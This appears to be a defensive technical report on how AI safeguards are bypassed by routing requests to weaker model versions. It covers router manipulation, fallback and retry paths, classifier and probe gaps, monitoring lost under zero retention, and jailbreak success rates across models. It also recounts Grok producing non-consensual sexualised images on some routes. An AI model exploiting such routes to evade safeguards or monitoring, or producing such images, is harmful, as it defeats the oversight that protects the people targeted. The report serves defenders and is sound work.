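# How AI safeguards are bypassed through older, smaller or unfiltered model versions, and how to prevent it

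## What a model downgrade is and why versions differ in protection

A model downgrade occurs when a request goes to a model, or through an access route, with weaker safeguards than the one that would otherwise have handled it. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use, such as training a model to refuse, separate filters on requests and answers, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring after the fact. Downgrades are possible because AI companies usually run several models. They keep old releases online for customers who built products on them, sell small models beside large ones, and offer all of these through websites, phone apps and programming interfaces. Safeguards differ between these models and access routes, sometimes by design and sometimes because nobody extended them to every one.

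A request for help exploiting a flaw in server software can meet different protections depending on which Anthropic model receives it. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, the request would probably trip a filter. Anthropic set up Fable 5 so that Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time, answers queries on some topics instead. Those topics include certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The few cyberdefence or infrastructure organisations that Anthropic admitted to a restricted programme can use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, which may well answer the request directly. A developer whose software calls Opus 4.8 by name never passes through Fable 5's filter and meets only the protections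 that Anthropic has put on Opus 4.8 itself.

A model downgrade is a reduction in safeguards, not in ability, though the two often decline together. Anthropic's hand-off to Opus 4.8, the weaker model, is a protective measure because, according to Axios, it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. But if a request slipped from Fable 5 to Mythos 5, that would be a downgrade even with no loss in answer quality.

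A *model version* is a particular model that can answer requests, whether a dated release, a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned copy (one trained further for a special purpose) or a compressed copy that runs on cheaper hardware. An *endpoint* is an address where software can send requests to a model. A *surface* is a place where people use a model, such as a website, a phone app or a button inside another product. A *route* is a complete path from a user to a model version, including every safeguard on the way. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two routes to essentially the same set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

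Often the user does not choose the route. A *router* is software that picks a model version for each request, usually to save cost. OpenAI built one into ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that decides between them from the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and the user's stated wishes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, a study of attacks on such software, set out the usual rule for a system with one strong and one weak model. For a request *q*, the router estimates the probability *P* that the strong model would give the better answer, and compares it with a threshold α that the operator has chosen:

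- if *P* ≥ α, the strong model answers;
- if *P* < α, the weak model answers.

Raising α sends more traffic to the weak model, which saves money. Harm is not a factor in this rule, so a dangerous request that looks easy goes to the weak model regardless of how well that model refuses such requests.

A *gateway* is software that sits between an application and several model providers and forwards, retries and logs requests. A *fallback* is a second model that receives a request when the first one fails, refuses or is blocked. Opus 4.8 is a fallback for Fable 5. In many applications, developers configured the fallback with only outages in mind.

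### Which protections carry over to another version

The gap between two models can be very large. Zhang and colleagues gave each of the two models in their test system 250 harmful prompts, made up of 50 plain questions and four disguised variants of each. GPT-4o, the strong model, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them, and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the weak one, to 76%. The models come from different companies, so the gap reflects differences in the companies' safety training as well as in model size, and a small and a large model from the same company may differ less. The pairing is still realistic, because the routers in the study came already trained to choose between Mixtral and an earlier OpenAI model.

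Such gaps persist even when a company has good safeguards on its best model, mostly because of where each safeguard is located. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, sorts safeguards by purpose: system safeguards keep a person who has access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep dangerous people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. This is a sensible way to plan protection for one deployment by one developer, but a safeguard's location matters more than its purpose when a request moves to another version.

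Refusal training adjusts a model's weights until it declines harmful requests, and the adjustments apply only to that model. What a company learns while training its next release does not improve the previous one unless someone retrains it, which is expensive and changes a product that customers chose for its stability. A fine-tuned copy starts with the original model's refusals, but the further training may weaken them. Refusal training is not enough by itself even on the newest models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current techniques are not robust enough, so Google DeepMind adds monitoring.

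A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that labels requests or answers as allowed or not. If it works on text alone, it can in principle guard any model. Anthropic's practice is good evidence for this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a classifier from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 and used it to guard the much larger Claude Opus 4. They compared it with an older classifier system guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7, and argued that the change of guarded model hardly mattered because the whole system's strength depends mainly on the classifier. If that is right, a company could put its best text classifier in front of an old release and recover much of the lost protection without changing the old model's weights.

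Not every classifier works on text alone, however. To save computation, both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned to *activation probes*, very small classifiers that take the guarded model's internal state as their input. While a model processes a request it computes, for every word or word fragment, a long list of numbers known as a hidden state. The simplest probe in Kramár and colleagues' paper multiplies each hidden state **x** by a list of learned weights **w**, averages the results over the whole request, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

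score = σ( average of **w**·**x** + *b* )

If the score exceeds a set threshold, the safeguard activates. The model has already computed the hidden states, so the probe adds almost no computation. But **w** fits the hidden states of one model. Another version's hidden states may have a different length, and even if the length is the same, there is no reason to expect the same position in the list to hold the same information. The company can reuse its labelled examples, but it has to run them through the other version and train a new probe. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones even within a single model, so there is no reason to trust a probe moved to different weights without retraining.

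Real systems combine the two kinds. In the one that Cunningham and colleagues recommend, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe with a text classifier. On an older model that has no probe, the system loses its first stage and part of its second. The company can go back to text classifiers for both stages, but Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system without probes needed about eight times as much computation as the one with them. Protection also adds proportionally more to the cost of running a small model. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a language model as capable as the one it guards can double the cost of service, and customers who picked a small model for its price will notice the increase. Outside protection is therefore hardest to pay for on the cheapest versions, which tend to need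 it most.

Account checks and monitoring are part of the service that runs the model. A company can verify customers before allowing sensitive work, and watch accounts for patterns of abuse, for every version behind the same login. These protections don't carry over when the model's weights are hosted elsewhere, for instance by a cloud provider with its own accounts and logs.

Even when a text classifier would work well on last year's model, it has no effect there until an engineer connects it to that model's endpoint. The gap in protection also widens over time. The AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess safeguards regularly because people keep finding new ways around them, and a release that is no longer reassessed keeps the defences it launched with.

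### Three ways a downgrade happens

The user may simply select the weaker version. Many services have a menu of models, and programming interfaces generally require the developer to name one. Nearly everyone who picks an older or smaller model has an innocent reason, such as price or speed.

When a router chooses the model, the user may be able to influence the choice. The security company Adversa AI reported that the wording of a prompt could push GPT-5's router towards a less protected model, which then answered requests that the strongest model refused. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* covered the finding and named GPT-4o and even GPT-3.5 among the possible destinations. That list is uncertain, because Adversa's researchers inferred the switching from inconsistent replies, and OpenAI's description of the router mentions only the fast model, the reasoning model and a mini version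 of each. Even if the list is wrong, any difference in protection between the models the router can choose is enough to create the weakness.

Software can also move a request to another model without anyone intending harm. In the arrangement OpenAI described in 2025, a mini version took over once a user reached a usage limit. Similarly, a gateway may switch models when a provider times out, and retry software may treat a refusal as an error and send the request to the next model in its list. The user may never learn of the switch. These cases are easy to overlook in a security review because nothing in them resembles an attack, but a harmful request that arrives when a switch happens still gets the weaker protection.

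A downgrade bypasses the current model's safeguards by using a different version, so improving those safeguards does not help. A jailbreak words or disguises a request so that a model answers what its safeguards should have stopped, and the remedy is to improve them. The two are easy to combine. Adversa's researchers found that some old jailbreaks, which GPT-5 alone would have resisted, worked again once the router had sent the request to an older model.

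A downgrade also differs from *model substitution*, in which a seller secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that replaces a large Llama model with a smaller or compressed one to increase its profit margin. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that the seller may do this for only a fraction of requests, so the practice can't be detected from any single response. Substitution defrauds the customer, whereas in a deliberate downgrade the customer may benefit and the service may be the one deceived. Substitution can still cause a downgrade as a side effect, since a developer who tested the safety of the advertised model doesn't know how the substitute behaves.

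### The precedent in internet encryption

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, has several versions, and a browser and server agree on which to use when they connect. Developers tend to keep weak old versions available so that old equipment still works, and an attacker on the network can target those versions. In *What's in a Downgrade?*, Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018) analysed fifteen published attacks. In the typical case they describe, someone interferes with the opening messages until both parties settle on a weaker mode than they "prefer and support".

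The best-known example is POODLE, which Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), then working at Google, disclosed in *This POODLE Bites*. TLS had a protected procedure for agreeing on a version, but some servers handled it badly, so browsers retried failed connections with progressively older versions. An attacker who could disrupt the network could make the newer attempts fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, an obsolete predecessor of TLS. A flaw in SSL 3.0 then let the attacker recover login cookies, using an average of 256 requests per byte. The attack worked because the retry logic, which engineers had added to keep the user experience smooth, bypassed the protected negotiation. An AI gateway that tries the next model after an error uses similar retry logic.

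Moeller and Langley (2015) introduced the first general fix in *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*, the standard RFC 7507. The browser adds a special value to any connection attempt that retries with a lower protocol version. If the server supports a higher version, the retry was unnecessary and the server refuses the connection. They note that a refusal does not prove an attack, since a network glitch can cause the same retry.

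TLS 1.3, first standardised in 2018 as RFC 8446, moved the warning to the server's side, and Rescorla's current text, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, keeps the mechanism. When a server that supports 1.3 agrees to an older version, it must end the random number in its reply with eight fixed bytes, the first seven of which spell DOWNGRD. A browser that also supports 1.3 checks for these bytes and ends the connection if it finds them. In most configurations, the server's digital signature covers the random number, so an attacker cannot remove the bytes undetected.

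Finally, in *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (RFC 8996), Moriarty and Farrell (2021) prohibited both versions and any fallback to them, thirteen years after TLS 1.2 had replaced them. They argued that supporting fewer versions leaves fewer targets and leads to fewer configuration mistakes, and that flaws discovered later in an old protocol may never be fixed in old software. They accepted that equipment unable to upgrade would no longer be able to connect. The same document retired the 2015 label, which was no longer needed without the old versions.

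All three fixes have counterparts for AI models, but the comparison is inexact in two ways. A server can tell that TLS 1.3 is better than 1.2 by comparing the version numbers, but models have no such ranking. A newer release may refuse more in one area and less in another, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. A service has to know how well each route is protected against the particular kind of harm before it can call a move between them a downgrade.

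The deeper difference from TLS is that the user of an AI service may want the weaker version. In TLS, the browser and the server both try to use the stronger version, and the attacker is a third party between them. Either end can therefore flag a downgrade, and the server can rely on a label from the browser because the browser's user has no reason to leave it out. Some abuse of AI routers follows this pattern. Zhang and colleagues describe an intermediary who tampers with other people's requests to run up costs or spoil the answers. When the aim is to get around safeguards, though, the attacker in their account is the user, who wants the weaker version and controls the software that would have to send the label. A warning in the reply would not help either, because it would go to the same user. The service has to choose the version itself and enforce that choice on its own machines, where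 the user cannot alter it.

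## List every route to a model and the safeguards on each

A company can enforce its choice of model version only on the routes it knows about, and it usually has more routes than its engineers could name from memory. Claude Opus 5 is available through at least nine surfaces, including the web and phone apps, a coding tool and a version for Microsoft 365, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Those surfaces automatically pass a request that triggers certain classifiers to a weaker model, but developers who use the programming interface have to set up that hand-off themselves. Cloud platforms that resell a model add more routes, with further differences.

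The remedy is a table with one row for each route to a model. Each row lists the model version, the classifiers on requests and answers, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), the account checks, the data retention period, the monitoring, the route's owner and the date of its last test.

### Building the inventory

The best starting point is evidence of traffic, such as invoices from model providers, the list of active access keys and the gateway's logs. These will reveal endpoints missing from product diagrams, like a prototype that somebody left running. Each team can then say which surfaces send requests to which endpoint. Two surfaces can share an entry only if they have exactly the same safeguards. For example, a website and a phone app that call the same model need separate entries if only the website has an output classifier.

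Whoever fills in the table should check the running system's settings and send test requests, because documentation can mislead. For example, Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for Google Cloud customers, lists "off" as the default for adjustable filters on recent Gemini models, but later marks a medium threshold as the default. Developers can avoid relying on the default by setting the threshold explicitly.

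If a route lacks a safeguard, the cell should read "none". A cell should stay blank only when nobody knows whether the route has that safeguard. The table below follows this rule for Fernhill, an invented company that sells a study assistant to schools.

| | Website chat | Phone app | Old phone app | Overnight marking | Voice tutor | Staff tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model version** | Large 3 | Large 3 | Large 2 | Small 3 | Voice 1 | Large 3, fine-tuned |
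| **Input classifier** | On | On | On | On | Transcript only | None |
| **Output classifier** | On | On | On | | Transcript only | None |
| **System prompt** | v9 | v9 | v4 | v2 | v3 | None |
| **Account checks** | School login | School login | School login | Teacher login | School login | Staff login |
| **Data retention** | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 7 days | 30 days | None |
| **Monitoring** | Across accounts | Across accounts | Across accounts | Per request | Across accounts | None |
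| **Owner** | Web team | Mobile team | Mobile team | Data team | Audio team | IT |
| **Last test** | Nov 2026 | Nov 2026 | Feb 2026 | Oct 2026 | Oct 2026 | Never |

The only blank cell is in the row for the overnight marking job, which looks well protected because it has an owner, an input classifier and a recent test. When the data team sends a test essay through, it finds that Fernhill's output classifier runs inside the program that delivers live answers to the website and apps. The marking job calls the model's endpoint directly and writes its results to a file, so nothing checks them. October's test missed this because it covered only whether the job rejected bad input. If a student hid a request inside an essay and the input classifier missed it, only Small 3's own refusals could prevent a harmful answer.

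The staff tool is missing more safeguards, but Fernhill knows they are missing. Its managers can decide whether a staff login is enough protection for a tool that only employees use, and the "never" in the last row is a reason to look again.

The date of the last test matters because a provider can change a filter without any action by the customer. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, a customer reported that inputs the filter had once blocked as high severity were now passing as low severity, although nobody had changed the configuration. The customer's first example is a harmless question in Korean about technology news, so Microsoft may have fixed a false positive (a harmless request that a safeguard blocks). Even so, the customer's earlier test results no longer described the filter in use.

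### Routes that inventories often miss

Batch jobs, like Fernhill's, send many requests together and collect the answers later, so they tend to skip the software that checks live conversations. The provider's own filters may still work, but they can report blocked requests in a different place. In the Gemini API, a blocked live request returns an error code, while a blocked background request gets the status "failed", with the reason in a separate list of errors, according to Google's *Safety settings*. A monitoring script that counts only live errors will miss the blocked background requests.

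Audio and image interfaces often have different filters from text interfaces, even within one provider's catalogue. Microsoft applies default filters to the models on its Foundry platform but excludes audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. Its documentation for the classic version of Foundry gives a medium severity threshold for hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content in text models. The threshold for image generation is low, so the filter also blocks milder material. Two of Meta's Llama models accept both images and text, but Microsoft's filters cover only the text. An inventory that lists "Microsoft default filters: on" for all of these models would be wrong about Whisper and would miss the gap in image filtering for the two Llama models.

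Fine-tuned copies are easy to miss because people think of them as the original model. Microsoft lets customers configure filters separately for each deployment, or instance of a model that they set up. A team that tightens the filter on the original therefore has to do the same on the copy's deployment.

Defaults also differ between cloud providers, and between versions at a single provider. A text application that relies on Microsoft's default filters would lose that layer if its developers moved it to Gemini, because Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. In late 2025 Google still listed "block some" as the default for models other than its newer stable releases, so a developer who never chose a threshold could lose a filter by upgrading. Google's reason is that the newer models are safe enough by themselves for most uses, and it keeps some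 protections permanently on, including those against child sexual abuse material. That choice is defensible, but it relies more on refusal training, which a fine-tuned copy may have lost.

Google Cloud does not update a model version's adjustable filter after release, though it may improve the filter for future versions. Two Gemini versions with the same threshold setting can therefore have filters of different quality, so the inventory should list the filter's version as well as its setting.

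Internal tools cause trouble partly because employees use them to test the product. On Google Cloud, filters set in the web console use only the probability that content is harmful, while the programming interface by default also uses the severity of the harm. An employee who tests a prompt in the console therefore learns little about whether the company's application will block it.

Old app versions keep the model name and safety settings that their developers wrote into them. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* tells developers to define the blocking thresholds in the app's code, next to the name of the model. Google's servers run the filters, but they follow the thresholds that the app sends. If the developers tighten those thresholds in an update, copies of the app without the update still send the old ones. A company can avoid this by keeping the settings on its own server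 and routing requests from every app version through it. Otherwise, each app version still in use needs its own entry in the list.

### Grok's image restrictions in 2026

In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI and his social network X restricted image editing by xAI's chatbot, Grok, on some routes, but people could still use other routes to make sexualised images of real people. The protections differed between routes, though outsiders can't tell whether every route ran the same model version.

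People could reach Grok's image tools in several ways. They could reply to a post on X and ask the Grok account for an edit, which then appeared in public. They could also use the chatbot's own interface inside X, or its separate app or website. In late December 2025, X added a button that let anyone edit any picture on the network without the poster's consent, as PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported.

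Users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (The New York Times, 2026) estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, sampled the account's output around the new year for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*. Of the sampled images, 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

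xAI first restricted Grok's image tools on 9 January, when users saw a message that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). The separate Grok app still made pictures for people without a subscription, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted the same day. TechSpot reported that the change stopped only free users who made requests in public replies, and that editing still worked elsewhere on X's desktop site and in its phone app. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that the change placed no meaningful limit on the model itself. In the inventory, xAI had strengthened the account check on one route and left the other cells unchanged.

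On 14 January X announced measures for all users, including paying ones. Its safety team said the Grok account would no longer let them edit pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or similar clothing. X would also block the generation of such images "via the Grok account and in Grok in X" wherever they were illegal. Kapoor (2026) quotes both commitments in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. Neither covers Grok's separate app or website.

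Public posts on X did improve. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of the Grok account's images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. X made its announcement on the 14th, so much of the fall probably came from the subscription limit or from unannounced changes. Grok could still generate far more explicit images on its app and website than on X, including full nudity. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity (Euronews, 2026).

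Those figures leave out the requests Grok refused. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a Reuters test of how often it complied. Nine reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, in scenarios where the person had not consented. Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. With so few prompts, the drop could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical prompts, so better protection was possible at the time.

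A reporter for The Verge later found that Grok still undressed men in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. It did so for free on the app, in the chatbot inside X and on the website, which did not require an account. Someone who tested the same routes only with photographs of women might have recorded them as fixed.

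In April X added another photo editor, with Grok-powered edits, to the window where users write posts, according to Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now*. No evidence suggests that this editor lacked the newer restrictions, but an addition like it needs an inventory entry and a test before launch. In June WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos that their subjects had not agreed to, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The website hid the dates, so some may have been old.

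Regulators also had trouble covering every route. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, said in October that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok service because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. It said that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing on that service around the time the investigation into X opened in January. The company later blocked pornographic images for people with British internet addresses, both in the app and through links, so protection on the separate service also depends on the user's country.

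The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks from their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok or mentioned it as a risk. She identified three variants of the chatbot and argued that X should have included it because it was either part of X's own service or a related system. X may dispute that reading of the law, but a practical inventory should still include Grok because X's users could reach it with a button on X.

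### Data retention and monitoring

Many classifiers judge one exchange at a time. Someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking parts and sends them in separate sessions or from separate accounts may never trigger one. A monitoring system can find the pattern only by comparing requests, which requires stored records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes this argument and adds the case of stolen login credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for unusual behaviour. Stored records also let a company that discovers a new way around its safeguards search the past month's traffic for earlier uses.

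Under *zero data retention*, the provider does not store prompts or answers after processing them. Many businesses want this, often because they handle medical, legal or financial information. Classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but monitoring that depends on stored text no longer works. If Fernhill bought a system for spotting misuse across accounts, the system would have no stored text from the staff tool to analyze.

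Anthropic's data retention rules differ by model. It keeps prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 for at least 30 days by default, whether customers use its own services or those of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same rule to later Fable releases and the restricted Mythos models, citing their much greater capability than earlier models and the fact that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Claude Opus 5 is not on that list and can run with zero retention. Opus 5's real-time classifiers and Anthropic's account checks still apply to customers who use it that way, but Anthropic has no 30-day record to check for misuse across requests, as it does with Fable 5.

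The release of Opus 5 was not careless, because the model is less capable than Fable 5 at some of the most dangerous work, such as long biology research projects, and customers have to qualify for zero retention, which keeps out most casual abusers. But a patient attacker inside an eligible company, or using its stolen credentials, would have good reason to prefer Opus 5. Anthropic offers zero retention on Opus 5 even to security organisations it has approved for looser cyber filters, and preventing misuse by those customers depends heavily on the account check.

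The 30-day rule also has exceptions. Anthropic temporarily lets eligible customers run the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications, until a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. Under the replacement, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse over a rolling period and send any warnings to the customer. OpenAI is testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which would send OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Both designs should preserve much of the monitoring that zero retention removes. Anthropic's seems better suited to catching a rogue employee or a thief than a customer whose management is involved, since the warnings go to the customer's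 own staff. The retention cell should therefore state who holds the records and who receives the warnings, as well as the number of days.

Retention settings are easy to record wrongly because they usually apply to a whole account or workspace rather than a single model. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, AWS offers Fable 5 only to customers who turn on data sharing with Anthropic, the model's provider. In June 2026, Fable 5 was available on Bedrock for three days before Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw it to comply with a US export control order. Some teams turned on sharing for a whole account in that time, and InfoQ (2026) advised them to restore the zero-retention default because sharing stayed on after the model was withdrawn. On Anthropic's own platform, an organisation with zero retention can turn on 30-day storage for individual workspaces (Anthropic, *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*),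 so two departments may have different settings.

The retention setting can determine which model answers. Developers can ask for a Claude model by the alias "best", which means Fable 5 if their organisation has access to it. For an organisation with zero retention, the same alias leads to an Opus model, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. The same code can therefore reach different models in two companies, with different classifiers and records. An inventory entry that gives the version as "best" doesn't show which model is in use.

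## Measure the weakest route and judge how much it matters

An inventory lists the safeguards on each route, but only a test can show how well they work. In a matched test, every route gets the same harmful and harmless requests and the same number of tries, and the same judge labels all the answers. The judge is usually another AI model but may be a person. The main result is each route's harm rate, which is the share of harmful requests that it answers harmfully. Researchers usually call this the attack success rate.

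Testers should send the requests through the live route, with the same filters and settings that users get, because testing the model without them covers only its refusal training.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The harmful requests have to be ones the company wants its models to refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined ten requests about politics that an earlier study had counted as violations of OpenAI's rules, and judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case. A model that answered the other nine would score badly despite doing little wrong.

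The requests should also cover every kind of harm the company cares about. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave twelve models 400 harmful requests, first in plain words and then wrapped in published jailbreak text. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, complied with 76% of the wrapped requests about fraud but only roughly 25% of those about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Testers who asked only about weapons would have missed its worst weakness.

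Testing with plain requests alone makes models look safer than they are. The largest Qwen2.5 model complied with 1.8% of Pal's plain requests and 12.6% of the wrapped ones. The two tests ranked the models in almost the same order, though, so the simpler plain test can suggest which models to examine first.

The test should include harmless requests because a route that blocks everything has a harm rate of zero. Some of these requests should look similar to harmful ones, as when a programmer asks for help repairing a known security flaw. The share of harmless requests that a route blocks or diverts is its false positive rate. The company needs both rates to tell a well-protected route from one that blocks too much to be useful.

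The number of tries affects the result more than people expect. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two attacks in which one had 392 tries per request and the other had one. The reported success rates, 89% and 31%, are therefore weak evidence of which attack was better.

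An average can also hide how much an attacker gains by repeating a request. A harm rate of 2% could mean that 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, so retrying doesn't help. It could also mean that every request works one time in fifty, which gives an attacker who tries 50 times a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can distinguish these cases only if they repeat each request and record each result.

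The method of judging success can affect the measured success rate even more than the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language. The attacks worked 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of 50 answers they checked from one target model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

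Using one judge for every route doesn't fully solve this, because the judge may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both answer harmfully half the time. A judge that is right about 80% of each system's answers could report harm rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, if it tends to raise false alarms on the first and miss harm on the second. In practice, Pal found that the judge agreed least with a human checker on the models with the highest harm rates. A person should therefore check a sample of answers from every route, including those that look safe.

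Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. With 400 requests, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. If a route gives no harmful answers to 300 requests, its true harm rate could still be as high as 1%.

### How much versions differ

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps private. The Cisco researchers sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In a separate test, the attacker could adapt over several turns of conversation, and the researchers recorded 6,986 of these attacks across the 15 models.

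Success rates for single prompts ranged from 2.19% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.91% against Amazon's Nova Micro. For multi-turn attacks, they ranged from 7.89% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. The models ranked very differently on the two tests. Single prompts succeeded less often against Gemini 3 Pro than against Nova 2 Lite (18.10% versus 34.05%), but multi-turn attacks succeeded far more often (73.35% versus 7.89%). Conley and Chang suggest manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, which would have flagged eight of the 15 models.

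Turning on reasoning mode, in which Grok 4.1 Fast works through a problem before it answers, cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. A product team could easily turn reasoning off to make answers faster or cheaper without thinking of it as a safety decision. The inventory should record this setting, and routes that differ in it need separate tests.

These figures describe models without the filters of a finished product. Cisco's team also chose many of the prompts because they were known to work, so the rates can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

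**Smaller models.** Safeguards are often much easier to bypass on the smaller models in a family. In Pal's test, wrapped requests succeeded 70.8% of the time on the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, 51.2% on the 7-billion model and 12.6% on the 72-billion one. Meta's Llama models showed a similar decline. Differences in setup may explain some of the gap, since Pal ran the small models in compressed form on a free cloud machine and the large ones through hosted services.

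Testing a model is still more reliable than judging its safety by its size. In the same study, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, had a harm rate of 25.4%, compared with 41.0% for Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion. In Cisco's comparison, multi-turn attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano and 24.68% of the time against the full GPT-5.4.

Companies compress a model by *quantization*, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of harmful medical requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits. Refusal rates varied much more between model families, from 10.2% to 74.9% before any compression. Earlier work reviewed in *Silent Alarm* (2026) shows that compression can also raise refusal rates, so the compressed copy has to be tested separately from the original.

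A model's refusal rate can stay about the same after compression even though it now answers harmful requests it used to refuse. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies compression of the cache, the model's temporary record of the conversation, which leaves the weights unchanged. Mixtral-8x7B refused 37.5% of 320 harmful requests with a full-precision cache and 38.4% with a 4-bit one, but with the 4-bit cache it complied with 15.8% of the requests it had previously refused. Someone able to use both configurations would therefore get harmful answers to more requests than someone using only one. With a 2-bit cache, the model refused only 6.6%. Since cache compression is a server setting, two endpoints could offer the same model under the same name but compress the cache differently.

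**Distilled models.** In *distillation*, developers train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The student can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when all the training tasks are harmless, according to *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026). Distillation may also amplify the teacher's flaws. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) suggests this is why students trained on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini became less safe, even though o1-mini itself failed on only 3.1% of jailbreak attempts. A company should not expect a distilled model to be as safe as its teacher.

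**Newer models.** New releases are often safer. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reporting AI vulnerabilities, runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the Fable 5 test ended early.

A catalogue of old attacks favours new models, however, because developers have had time to train against those attacks. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used an AI attacker that wrote new attacks for each target. The attacker made 15,652 attempts on each of three Anthropic models, using the same list of harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The success rate was 5.76% on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and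 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1.

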